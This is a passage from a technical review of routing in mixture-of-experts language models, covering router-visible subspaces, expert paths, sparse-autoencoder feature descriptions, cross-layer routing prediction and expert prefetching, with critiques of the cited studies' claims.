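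The router's coordinates are therefore less predictable from one layer to the next, and the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. But principal components are an extreme comparison, because the largest patterns in the stream may also be the most stable. Labzin and colleagues mention random subspaces of equal size as a further control, but give no figures for them in this comparison.

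### Language, token identity and position

Earlier studies had compared routing with the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position. Information about all three was mainly in the blind part. Ye and colleagues measured how much of it their probes could extract for each property, restricting the token test to the 100 most common tokens. The blind part contained more in every layer of all six models. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last ones.

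They infer that routers in the middle layers do not select experts by these properties, which would explain why earlier studies found only weak correlations. The narrower gap in early layers fits what is seen in OLMoE's first routers, where the token embedding has a high score variance and its sub-scores cluster by part of speech. But the difference in size also affects this comparison, since 1,920 dimensions can hold more information about almost anything than 128 can.

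*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* found that records of selected experts reveal substantial information about the input tokens, as Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Routing Reveals Membership*. The selections depend only on the visible parts and any fixed biases, so the visible parts of at least some layers, taken together, must contain this information.

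Information can affect a router's scores even if the router wasn't trained to use it. Tan and colleagues tried to detect whether a text had been in a model's fine-tuning data. For OLMoE fine-tuned on arXiv papers, adding each expert's average routing probability to signals from the model's output raised the detection rate from 86.9% to 95.3%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The improvement was just as large when the router's weights were frozen during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had changed the hidden states, and some of the change happened to fall in directions that the frozen router read.

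### Expert paths

A sequence of routing choices across layers may be more informative than one router's choice, which may be too coarse to mean much. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that had followed the same path. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They describe single experts as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, and paths as monosemantic, meaning that each corresponds to a single concept.

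One paper's opening example follows 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different routing paths. Since the token is the same, the hidden states must differ because of context. But type annotations occur only in code, so the paths of their colons could depend on the colon's function or just on the surrounding code. Comparing these colons with others in Python, such as those after an "if" condition, would show which.

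Length alone also makes a path very specific. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and two tokens share a path only if they go to the same expert in all nine layers. To test whether the visible part was responsible for the meaningful groups, Ye and colleagues sorted the visible parts, the blind parts and the full hidden states into 32 clusters per layer, then grouped tokens that had the same clusters in all nine layers. They counted how many different tokens appeared in a sample of ten from each group.

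| Clustered vectors | Different tokens per sample of ten |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |

Groups based on the blind part contained almost only one repeated token, while those based on the visible part contained different words with a similar role. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases. The abstract's claim that clusters in the visible part are "substantially more monosemantic" is therefore stronger than this test supports, since the clusters were more varied in vocabulary but about equally interpretable. This test, too, lacks a control with random 32-dimensional subspaces. Keeping only 32 of 2,880 dimensions discards most of the detail that distinguishes one word from another, and that alone might group different words together.

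### Similar hidden states, similar scores

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains specialisation without assigning any meaning to experts. A router is a linear map, so it must give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states. Texts from one domain will therefore share experts to the extent that their hidden states are similar.

Their bound makes this precise. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the leading principal components of a sample of hidden states. For tokens $i$ and $j$,

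$$\lVert W_G(u_i-u_j)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_G\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(u_i-u_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert W_G(I-\Pi)(u_i-u_j)\rVert$$

The proof separates the difference between the two hidden states into a part inside the leading components and a part outside them. The router can stretch a vector inside the leading components by a factor of at most $\lVert W_G\Pi\rVert$. So if the part outside is negligible, a small difference in hidden states produces only a small difference in scores.

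Wang and colleagues tested this on every pair of tokens in 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too, because two hidden states can be far apart in the blind part, the directions that the router does not read.

According to the abstract, similarity of hidden states is "necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity of expert use. These results contradict the claim that it is necessary, as does the three-dimensional example, where (5, 2, 7) and (5, 2, −7) are far apart but receive identical scores. Similarity is also not strictly sufficient for the same selection. The vectors (5, 0.1, 7) and (5, −0.1, 7) are close together but go to different experts, because the scores are 5.1 and 4.9 for the first vector and 4.9 and 5.1 for the second. Similar scores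 guarantee the same selection only when the selection margins are large enough.

The bound is also looser than the text suggests. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 1,200 principal components, the actual differences in scores were far below the bound. The bound was not much tighter than the simplest one, which multiplies the distance between the hidden states by the router's largest singular value.

Wang and colleagues tested what the smaller components contribute by keeping only the leading components of the hidden states at layer 10 and checking whether tokens still had the same expert at each rank. The top expert usually stayed the same, but even with 1,200 of 2,048 components kept, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A few strong directions may be enough to explain the first choice, the only one Ye and colleagues probed, but the rest of the selection also depends on much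 smaller components.

### Load balancing and shared directions

Hidden states often have a large part in common, and Wang and colleagues argue that load balancing during training teaches the router to ignore it. Write each hidden state as $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the common part and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When scores are small, softmax is approximately linear, and the average routing probabilities over $N$ experts are

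$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}\tilde W_G\,\mu$$

where $\tilde W_G$ is the centred router and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. Perfectly even use of experts requires the second term to be zero, so the common part must give every expert the same score. A component that writes nearly the same vector at every token could therefore be very long and still have little influence on the selection.

In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, hidden states grew more alike in the later layers but the router's outputs did not, and the router's weights aligned poorly with the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without the penalty, showed no such suppression of the shared direction. However, it was also trained with a different optimiser, and its hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight,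 a second pair, have identical architectures but also differ in both the penalty and the optimiser. Separating the effects of the two would require training models that differ in only one of them.

### The limits of the geometric account

On web and mathematical texts, sequences with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs from different datasets were less similar in both their hidden states and the experts they used. Differences in hidden states, rather than anything specific to the router, could therefore account for the domain specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE. These results don't explain why the model represents two texts alike.

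The similarities often do not match human categories. Wang and colleagues ran solutions that 60 models wrote for 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same overlap as between one model's solutions to different problems. The style of the model that wrote a solution apparently affected expert use as much as the mathematics did.

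In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts. The experts differed only once the model began answering the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers are already preparing the model's reply, which opens in much the same way for every prompt. This is consistent with the earlier finding that routing in OLMoE's late layers is more closely related to the next token than to the current one.

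These results are compatible with the paths that Ye and colleagues found. A path describes one token across many layers, whereas usage frequencies average over all the tokens in a text and can hide any pattern in the routing of individual tokens.

### Describing the features that a router responds to

*RouterInterp* looks for readable descriptions of what sends tokens to an expert. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

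$$x \approx b + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f$$

Each $d_f$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $z_f$ measures how active it is at the current token. The OLMoE dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at once. The gpt-oss-20b dictionary has 131,072, of which 64 or 128 are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as injuries or electronic components.

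The active features predict routing fairly well. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used them reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on counts of which tokens each expert usually receives. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

To find the features that matter for an expert $n$, the method estimates how much each one adds to the expert's selection margin $m_n$:

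$$c_{nf} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla m_n$$

It then keeps the features whose contribution is larger when the router selects the expert than when it does not. If the normalisation divisor and the layer's attention output stay fixed, this measure, $c_{nf}$, is the sub-score that the vector $z_f d_f$ gives to expert $n$, minus the sub-score it gives to the expert at the cut-off. This identity is new to this report. The feature takes the place of a component, and the subtraction removes anything that raises all scores equally.

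A language model next reads passages where the feature is active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. It then writes a description of the expert, which a second model uses to predict whether the router will select the expert in new passages. For an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and diodes and resistors.

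| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

An earlier abstract of *RouterInterp* reported a 77% improvement over prior methods on gpt-oss-20b. The October 2026 version gives about 65% over the lookup table, which matches the scores above. Much of that improvement comes from having a language model write the descriptions. Descriptions based on ordinary passages, without any features, already scored 0.42, so the features add about 18%. An F1 of 0.49 is well above the 0.26 a classifier would get by always predicting selection, but much of each expert's routing remains unexplained.

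### Are the features of an expert related?

*RouterInterp* proposes that each expert handles several unrelated narrow topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, and load balancing on small batches pushes similar tokens to different experts. To test the idea, the paper sorted feature descriptions into 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

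If each expert had one coherent domain, the count should be near 1. Assigning features at random to 50 clusters of equal size would give about 16.6. The experts clearly cover more than one topic, but by this baseline their features are more closely related than random ones. How much more is uncertain because real clusters differ in size, so random features would fall into fewer than 16.6 of them. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better baseline.

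The results also depend on how well the autoencoder captures the part of the hidden state that the router reads. Training minimises the error over the whole hidden state, most of which the router does not read. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the reconstruction misses 19–23% of the variance, and this is the only tested layer where individual coordinates predicted routing better than features did. Measuring the error only in the part the router reads would show how much the router could be responding to something the features leave out. The autoencoders also take their input from the residual stream before the layer's attention, so their features cannot describe what that attention adds just before the router.

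### What was read and which component wrote it

Features and components divide the same score in different ways. Suppose a router sees the word "self" in a Python file, and two feature directions contribute to an expert's score, one for Python code and one for the word "self". The token embedding and one attention head wrote the vector. The numbers are invented:

| | Python code | The word "self" | Sub-score |
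|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention head | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Contribution of the feature | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The bottom row shows the feature attribution, with two thirds of the score coming from information about Python code. The last column shows the component attribution, with equal contributions from the embedding and the head. Neither set of totals determines the other. A researcher could not tell from the feature totals which head to remove, or from the sub-scores what information the head had contributed.

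The table can be only partly filled in for a real model. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, which divides exactly among the components. The encoder then keeps only the largest sums and sets the rest to zero. A component can therefore switch a feature on or off by moving the feature's sum across this threshold, just as it can change which experts are selected when their scores are close. Assigning the component a fixed share of the feature's activity would not capture this effect.

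## How well earlier routing predicts later routing

A claim that routing persists across layers can mean three things. One component's vector may keep contributing to later routers' scores, as M2E92's does in Qwen3; sub-scores measure this. Routers in different layers may read similar directions of the residual stream, which a comparison of their weights would reveal. Or the experts selected in one layer may predict those selected in later layers, which can be measured with a predictor fitted on many tokens. Most recent work has measured this predictability, which is weak evidence for the other two.

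### Prediction without lasting influence

In an invented model, the token embedding is (2, 0) for words in code and (−2, 0) for words in prose. The layer-1 router has the row (1, 0) for expert A and (−1, 0) for expert B, so code goes to A and prose to B. Expert A writes (0, 3) and B writes (0, −3). The layer-2 router has the row (1, 0) for expert C and (−1, 0) for expert D.

Code therefore goes to A and then C, and prose goes to B and then D, so the selection in layer 1 always predicts the selection in layer 2. But the outputs of A and B give C and D sub-scores of zero, so swapping those outputs would not change the selection in layer 2. The prediction holds because both routers read the first number in the stream, which comes from the embedding and is not changed by any expert.

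In this example the embedding contributes to both routers, but the first selection could predict the second without that. Suppose the layer-2 router reads the second number instead, A and B write to neither number, and an attention head between the two routers writes (0, 2) for code and (0, −2) for prose. The embedding now affects only the first router, the head affects only the second, and the routers read perpendicular directions. The first selection still predicts the second perfectly, because the embedding and the head both depend on whether the text is code.

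### Predicting scores from earlier selections

Hao Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) tested in *Beyond the Previous Layer* whether expert selections from layers before the previous one help predict a router's scores when the previous layer's selection is already known. For each token, they recorded each layer's selected experts as a list of ones and zeros. They then fitted a linear predictor of a later router's centred scores from these lists and measured its R² on other tokens. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the predictor does no better than always predicting the average score.

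| Earlier selections used | OLMoE, layer 12 | JetMoE, layer 12 | JetMoE, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer only | 0.599 | 0.209 | 0.139 |
| Previous 2 layers | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.249 |
| Previous 4 layers | 0.647 | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Previous 8 layers | 0.663 | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| Previous 11 layers | 0.665 | – | – |

They number layers from 1, so their layer 12 is this report's layer 11, and only eleven layers come before it. In OLMoE, most of the gain comes from the nearest layers. Going from eight preceding layers to all eleven adds only 0.003.

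The OLMoE analysis was exploratory and has a weakness. Hao Li and colleagues compressed the previous layer's selection from 64 numbers to 16, then used another 16 for the older selections. The older selections could therefore have improved the prediction by restoring information that compression had removed from the previous layer's selection.

The JetMoE experiment avoids this problem because JetMoE selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer, so the predictor could use the latest selection uncompressed. Before running the test, Hao Li and colleagues registered the two target layers, the comparison between four layers and one, and the criteria for success. The gains were 0.143 at layer 12 (95% interval 0.110 to 0.179) and 0.205 at layer 20 (0.169 to 0.244).

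A linear predictor might miss some of the information in the latest selection, so small neural networks were also trained on the same data. With only the latest selection, their R² was just 0.001 and 0.009 higher than the linear predictor's. Adding the three older selections raised R² by a further 0.171 and 0.219. The gains were still 0.164 and 0.219 when the comparison network, which saw only the latest selection, was enlarged to have almost as many parameters as the network with the history.

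This control is convincing for JetMoE because choosing two of eight experts gives only 28 possible pairs. A table of the average scores that follow each pair would predict as well as the latest selection alone allows, and a small network can come close to matching that table.

The small number of possible expert pairs may also explain why routing history helps so much in JetMoE. A choice among 28 pairs carries at most 4.8 bits of information about a token, while a choice of 8 from 64 experts in OLMoE can carry up to 32 bits. Each JetMoE selection is therefore a coarse record of the hidden state, and several selections describe it better than one.

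Older selections can help predict later routing even if nothing in the stream changes. Suppose the stream contains a number $x$ that stays the same through three layers. The first router switches experts when $x$ passes 0, the second switches when $x$ passes 1, and the third gives an expert the score $x$. If the second router's selection shows that $x$ is below 1, the first router's selection shows whether $x$ is also below 0. Using both selections therefore predicts the third router's score better than using the second alone, although neither selection influenced that score.

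In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, an earlier selection can affect later layers only through what the selected experts add to the residual stream. If you knew the full residual stream at every position, also knowing the older selections would therefore not improve a prediction of later routing. Hao Li and colleagues used only the identities of the selected experts, not the hidden states or the router's scores. They state that their findings do not establish causal memory.

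The samples are also small. The main comparisons used 512 tokens for fitting and 256 for testing, all from the same late position in 128-token blocks of encyclopaedia text. The results cover two models and three target routers. They do not measure how well routing history predicts routing near the start of a text, where massive activations and short contexts make routing unusual.

In a separate experiment, Hao Li and colleagues tried to use history to improve routing. They trained policies that chose among five routing actions at layer 12 of OLMoE. Choosing the best action for every token would have lowered the average loss by 0.045 nats, but the policy with a cache of earlier expert information lowered it by only 0.0015, with an interval from a reduction of 0.0057 to an increase of 0.0028. For every learned policy, the untrained starting version did best on the validation data. The result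 is therefore stronger evidence that these policies are hard to train than that history has little value.

### Why selections predicted better than expert outputs

The most surprising result is that the selection of experts in earlier layers predicted layer 12's router scores in OLMoE much better than those experts' output vectors did. With the predictor's inputs compressed to 32 numbers, all earlier selections together gave an R² of 0.67, while the output vectors, ordered by their experts' rank in the router's scores, gave only 0.07. Adding the outputs to the selections left R² at 0.67. This seems to conflict with attributing router scores to expert outputs.

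These results are compatible because sub-scores divide the router's scores exactly, whereas the 0.07 measures only what a linear predictor can recover from a compressed version of the expert outputs alone.

The compression used principal components, which keep the directions of greatest variance whether or not they affect the router. Suppose an expert's output is $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is either 1 or −1, and the next router depends only on $b$. Keeping one component preserves 99% of the variance but discards $b$, so the prediction has an R² of zero. This could easily happen in OLMoE, where most directions of the stream have no effect on a router's choice.

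Hao Li and colleagues report that compression kept 52% of the variance in the selections. It kept 15% for a fuller record that combined the outputs with the identities of the experts that produced them, and R² for that record was 0.34. They give no figure for the outputs alone. As the example shows, compression can keep a high percentage of the variance and still lose the relevant part.

Ordering the outputs by rank also makes them harder for a linear predictor to use. The first position holds the output of the highest-scoring expert, which can be any of the 64, and the predictor has to apply the same weights whichever expert it is.

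Another of their experiments shows how much the format matters. It compared three records of the same expert outputs, each compressed to 64 numbers:

| Record of earlier expert outputs | R², layer 8 | R², layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the selected experts' outputs | 0.190 | 0.287 |
| Each output in a place reserved for its expert | 0.299 | 0.462 |
| The same outputs with the places shuffled | −0.001 | 0.004 |

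Before compression, the shuffled outputs had the same sum as in the first row, so they contained everything needed to reach 0.190 and 0.287. After compression, their scores were close to zero. A low R² for compressed outputs is therefore not evidence that the outputs have little influence on routing.

The comparison would be fairer if it kept the 64 sub-scores that each earlier layer gives to the target router's experts, rather than the directions in which expert outputs vary most. These sub-scores contain the layer's entire direct contribution to the scores.

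### Aligning the coordinates of different routers

A router's selections record only which experts scored highest, which leaves out most of what the router computes. Labzin and colleagues studied the continuous coordinates that determine those scores. For each layer $\ell$, they collected the directions that can change the differences between experts' scores in a matrix $U_\ell$, then computed the hidden state's coordinates along them, $x_\ell = U_\ell^\top h_\ell$.

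The axes are arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the router's weights accordingly leaves every score unchanged. The first coordinate in one layer therefore need not correspond to the first in the next. To make the layers comparable, they searched for a rotation $Q_\ell$ for each layer that brings its tokens as close as possible to a common template $M$:

$$\min_{\{Q_\ell\},\,M}\ \sum_\ell \lVert X_\ell Q_\ell - M\rVert_F^2$$

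Each row of $X_\ell$ contains one token's centred and scaled coordinates. Labzin and colleagues then fitted a single linear map, $z_{\ell+1} \approx A z_\ell + b$, to predict one layer's rotated coordinates $z$ from the previous layer's. They fitted and tested the map on different sequences from WikiText-2.

| Model | One map, no alignment | Alignment, no change between layers | Alignment and one map | Separate map for each pair of layers |
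|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OLMoE, fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM model with shared experts | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The values are R² for the next layer's coordinates. The single map's R² is 79–90% of that of the separate maps. Random rotations did not produce the improvement, and shuffling the correspondence between tokens removed almost all of it. The value for Phi-tiny-MoE is less certain than the others, because another comparison in the paper, on larger test samples, gives 0.42 instead of 0.71. The other three models have similar values in both comparisons.

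Alignment makes it possible to reuse one map across layers. It does not make the next layer's coordinates much more predictable, because a separate map for each pair of layers can already account for any rotation. The last column of the table therefore shows roughly how predictable the coordinates were before alignment.

Aligning the layers saves fewer parameters than Labzin and colleagues suggest. For OLMoE, they compare about 4,000 parameters for the single map with 60,500 for the separate maps. But each 63-dimensional rotation has 1,953 free parameters, so the rotations for 16 layers add about 31,000. This brings the aligned model to about 35,000 parameters, 58% as many as the separate maps.

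### Whether alignment contradicts the changing visible part

Ye and colleagues found that the router-visible part of the hidden state changes substantially between neighbouring layers. This is compatible with Labzin and colleagues' finding because the two groups measured different things. Ye and colleagues compared a token's visible parts in the stream's own coordinates, where a change of direction lowers their similarity. Labzin and colleagues rotated each layer's coordinates before comparing the layers, which removes any change of direction that all tokens share.

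For example, suppose one router reads only the first number of the hidden state and the next router reads only the second. One token has the hidden state (3, 3) at both routers, and another has (−2, −2). The first token's visible parts are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of zero because the routers read perpendicular directions. But both routers read 3 for the first token and −2 for the other, so the tokens keep the same arrangement and their aligned coordinates match perfectly.

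A high R² after alignment is therefore evidence that later routing coordinates are predictable, not that routers read the same directions. To test the latter, a researcher could measure the overlap between two routers' directions:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(\ell, m) = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_\ell^\top U_m\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap equals 1 if the two routers read the same $r$-dimensional subspace. For unrelated subspaces in a $d$-dimensional stream, it averages $r/d$, or about 0.03 in OLMoE. Comparing directions in the stream before normalisation would require first multiplying each router's rows by its layer's learned factors $\gamma$. Labzin and colleagues computed the matrices $U_\ell$ but did not report their overlap.

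Averaging or sharing router weights across layers badly harmed the models, which shows that trained routers are not interchangeable. The routers might still use similar directions, because two routers could use exactly the same subspace and assign its regions to differently numbered experts.

### Predicting coordinates and predicting experts

A high R² does not guarantee correct experts either. In OLMoE, Labzin and colleagues reduced the number of routing coordinates and measured how well the shared map predicted the next layer:

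| Coordinates kept | R² | Selected experts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 49% |
| 16 | 0.59 | 57% |
| 31 | 0.54 | 64% |
| 63 | 0.49 | 70% |

The two strongest coordinates are the easiest to predict, but they provide little information about which eight experts the router will select. Close selections often depend on the remaining coordinates, which are harder to predict. The R² values reported by Hao Li and colleagues therefore do not measure the share of experts predicted correctly.

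To test whether the predictions are good enough for the model to use, Labzin and colleagues replaced the routing coordinates in a few layers with ones carried forward from an earlier layer. In Granite's layers 9–13, the loss rose by 0.007 nats when the coordinates were aligned and passed through the learned map, 0.014 when they were aligned but otherwise unchanged, and 0.112 when they were mapped without alignment. In OLMoE's layers 8–9, the loss rose by 0.032 with the map and 0.038 with unchanged coordinates. Most of the benefit in Granite thus came from alignment rather than the learned map.

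Errors accumulated over longer stretches. In Phi-tiny-MoE, predicting the coordinates for layers 22–31 raised the loss by 0.302 nats, only slightly less than the 0.322 nats from carrying earlier coordinates forward unchanged. These tests show that an earlier state can sometimes substitute for a later one when selecting experts, but not which component made the two states similar.

### Prefetching as a test of recent contributions

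Predicting routing is useful when a model's experts do not all fit in fast memory, because it lets a system prefetch the next layer's experts, or load them before they are needed. A common method feeds the current router's input into a later layer's router and loads the experts that score highest.

This method has a close connection to sub-scores, which is new here. Write $h^\ell$ for the stream at router $\ell$ before normalisation. The scores of the router $d$ layers later are

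$$s_n^{\ell+d} = g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot h^\ell}{\rho} \;+\; \sum_{c=\ell}^{\ell+d-1} s_n(m^c) \;+\; \sum_{c=\ell+1}^{\ell+d} s_n(a^c)$$

where $g_n$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ all belong to the later layer. Feeding $h^\ell$ into the later router omits the two sums. For a linear router without a bias, it gives the same ranking as subtracting the sub-scores of everything written since router $\ell$. One layer ahead, the omitted terms come from just two sources: the experts of layer $\ell$ and the attention layer that follows them.

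The accuracy of this kind of prefetching therefore shows how much of the selection the earlier stream had already determined. If prefetching recovers 83% of the selected experts, the other 17% were selected only because of what the layers in between added to the stream. This split is exact if the system normalises the earlier stream with the later layer's factors. Many systems reuse the current layer's normalised input instead, which adds some error.

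Reported accuracies for predicting routing one layer ahead are usually high. *HOBBIT* (2024) predicted Mixtral's highest-scoring expert correctly 96% of the time, while *DAOP* (2025) reports 84% accuracy for the same model. *HOBBIT*'s figure may be higher because it counts only the top expert, which tends to be selected by a larger margin than the second.

In *SpecPrefetch*, Kong, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested an existing prediction method that needs no training and relies on the similarity between neighbouring routers' inputs. On five benchmarks, its eight predictions included 81–85% of the eight experts selected in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a version of Qwen3 that also processes images. Small trained adapters raised this to 85–89%.

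Prediction accuracy can differ greatly between layers. In a system for trillion-parameter models, *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) measured an average recall of 65% one layer ahead, but recall for individual layers ranged from 1% to 84%. *LayerScope* (2025) found that the patterns useful for prediction differ between groups of layers in Mixtral, DeepSeek, Moonlight and Qwen3 models.

### How accuracy falls with distance

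Fewer studies report accuracy at several distances, and they measure it differently. *HOBBIT* found that prediction accuracy for Mixtral's top expert fell from 96% one layer ahead to around 90% two or three layers ahead.

In *ExpertFlow*, Shen, Chu and colleagues (2025) fitted exponential curves to the decline in prediction accuracy as layers get farther apart, using a DeepSeek model and two Qwen models. With the later layer's router applied to the earlier layer's hidden state, the curves level off at 26–33%. With a trained predictor that also used token identities and the experts selected in earlier layers, they level off at 60–65%. These percentages are the limits of the fitted curves and were not measured at a particular distance.

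Shen and colleagues' description of the accuracy measure also cannot be right. They define it as the share of correctly predicted entries in a list of ones and zeros, one for each expert. If the router selects 6 of 64 experts, predicting all zeros would then score 91%, far above the reported values. The trained predictor may also have had an unfair advantage, because its inputs include selections from "all previous layers", and they do not say whether they left out the layers it was supposed to skip.

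In *MoEless*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) predicted how many tokens in a batch each expert would receive, up to five layers ahead. Accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead, and was lowest in the early layers, where the inputs to neighbouring routers were least similar. The early-layer result fits the way the residual stream grows, because each added vector makes up a larger share of the stream near the start of the model. However, batch totals are easier to predict than the experts selected for each token, because errors on different tokens can cancel out.

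The selections that Hao Li and colleagues used also become less informative the further they are from the target layer. In OLMoE, the selection one layer before the target explained 60% of the variance in the target's scores when used alone. This fell to 49% at four layers before, 42% at eight and 14% at eleven.

*OD-MoE* (2025) predicted 99.94% of a model's expert activations by running a compressed copy of the entire model ahead of it, so the loss of accuracy does not come from randomness in routing. The copy computed what the intermediate layers would add to the hidden state, which a prediction from an earlier hidden state has to guess or ignore.

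Trained predictors can learn some of what the intervening layers will add to the residual stream. If an expert in layer 5 always writes a similar vector for nouns, a predictor can anticipate its effect on layer 6 before the expert runs. Applying the later layer's router to the earlier stream measures only what the stream already contains in the directions that router reads. A trained predictor's accuracy also reflects how regular the later additions are, so it is a poor estimate of how long any existing vector keeps its influence.

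### Routers with a memory of their own

Some architectures link routers across layers by design. RMoE passes a recurrent state from one router to the next, and PathMoE shares parameters between the routers in consecutive blocks. If earlier routing predicts later routing in these models, this would partly reflect the design, so it would not show that ordinary routers depend on one another.

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* tested the effect of a lasting state by giving the routers of small models based on SmolLM2 and Gemma a separate state of 128 numbers, which the experts could not read. In one version, each layer added a learned vector to the state. In the control version, each layer replaced the state with its own vector.

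Classifiers then predicted the top expert four or eight layers later from the state alone. They were more accurate with the accumulated state than with the replaced one, by 19.4 percentage points in the SmolLM2 models and 12.2 points in the Gemma models, with gains in all three training runs of each. Accumulated values could range from −5 to 5 and replaced values only from −1 to 1, so accumulation may not account for the whole improvement.

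Predicting later routing did not require the separate accumulated state. Classifiers that used 128 dimensions of the ordinary hidden state reached 83% in SmolLM2 and 84% in Gemma, averaged over distances of one, four and eight layers, compared with 81% and 77% for classifiers that used the accumulated state. These figures exclude tokens where the earlier and later layers selected experts with the same index numbers.

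The paper also applied the sub-score method of Wengang Li and colleagues to matching models without the extra state. It removed earlier components one at a time, reran the later layers, and measured the change in the gap between the second-ranked expert, which the router had selected, and the third, which it had not. The rank correlation between the attribution scores and these changes was 0.57 in SmolLM2 and 0.62 in Gemma. Scores that also used gradients, which partly account for how later layers respond, reached 0.72 and 0.78. A component's lasting direct contribution predicts its total effect on a later routing decision moderately well, at least in these small models.
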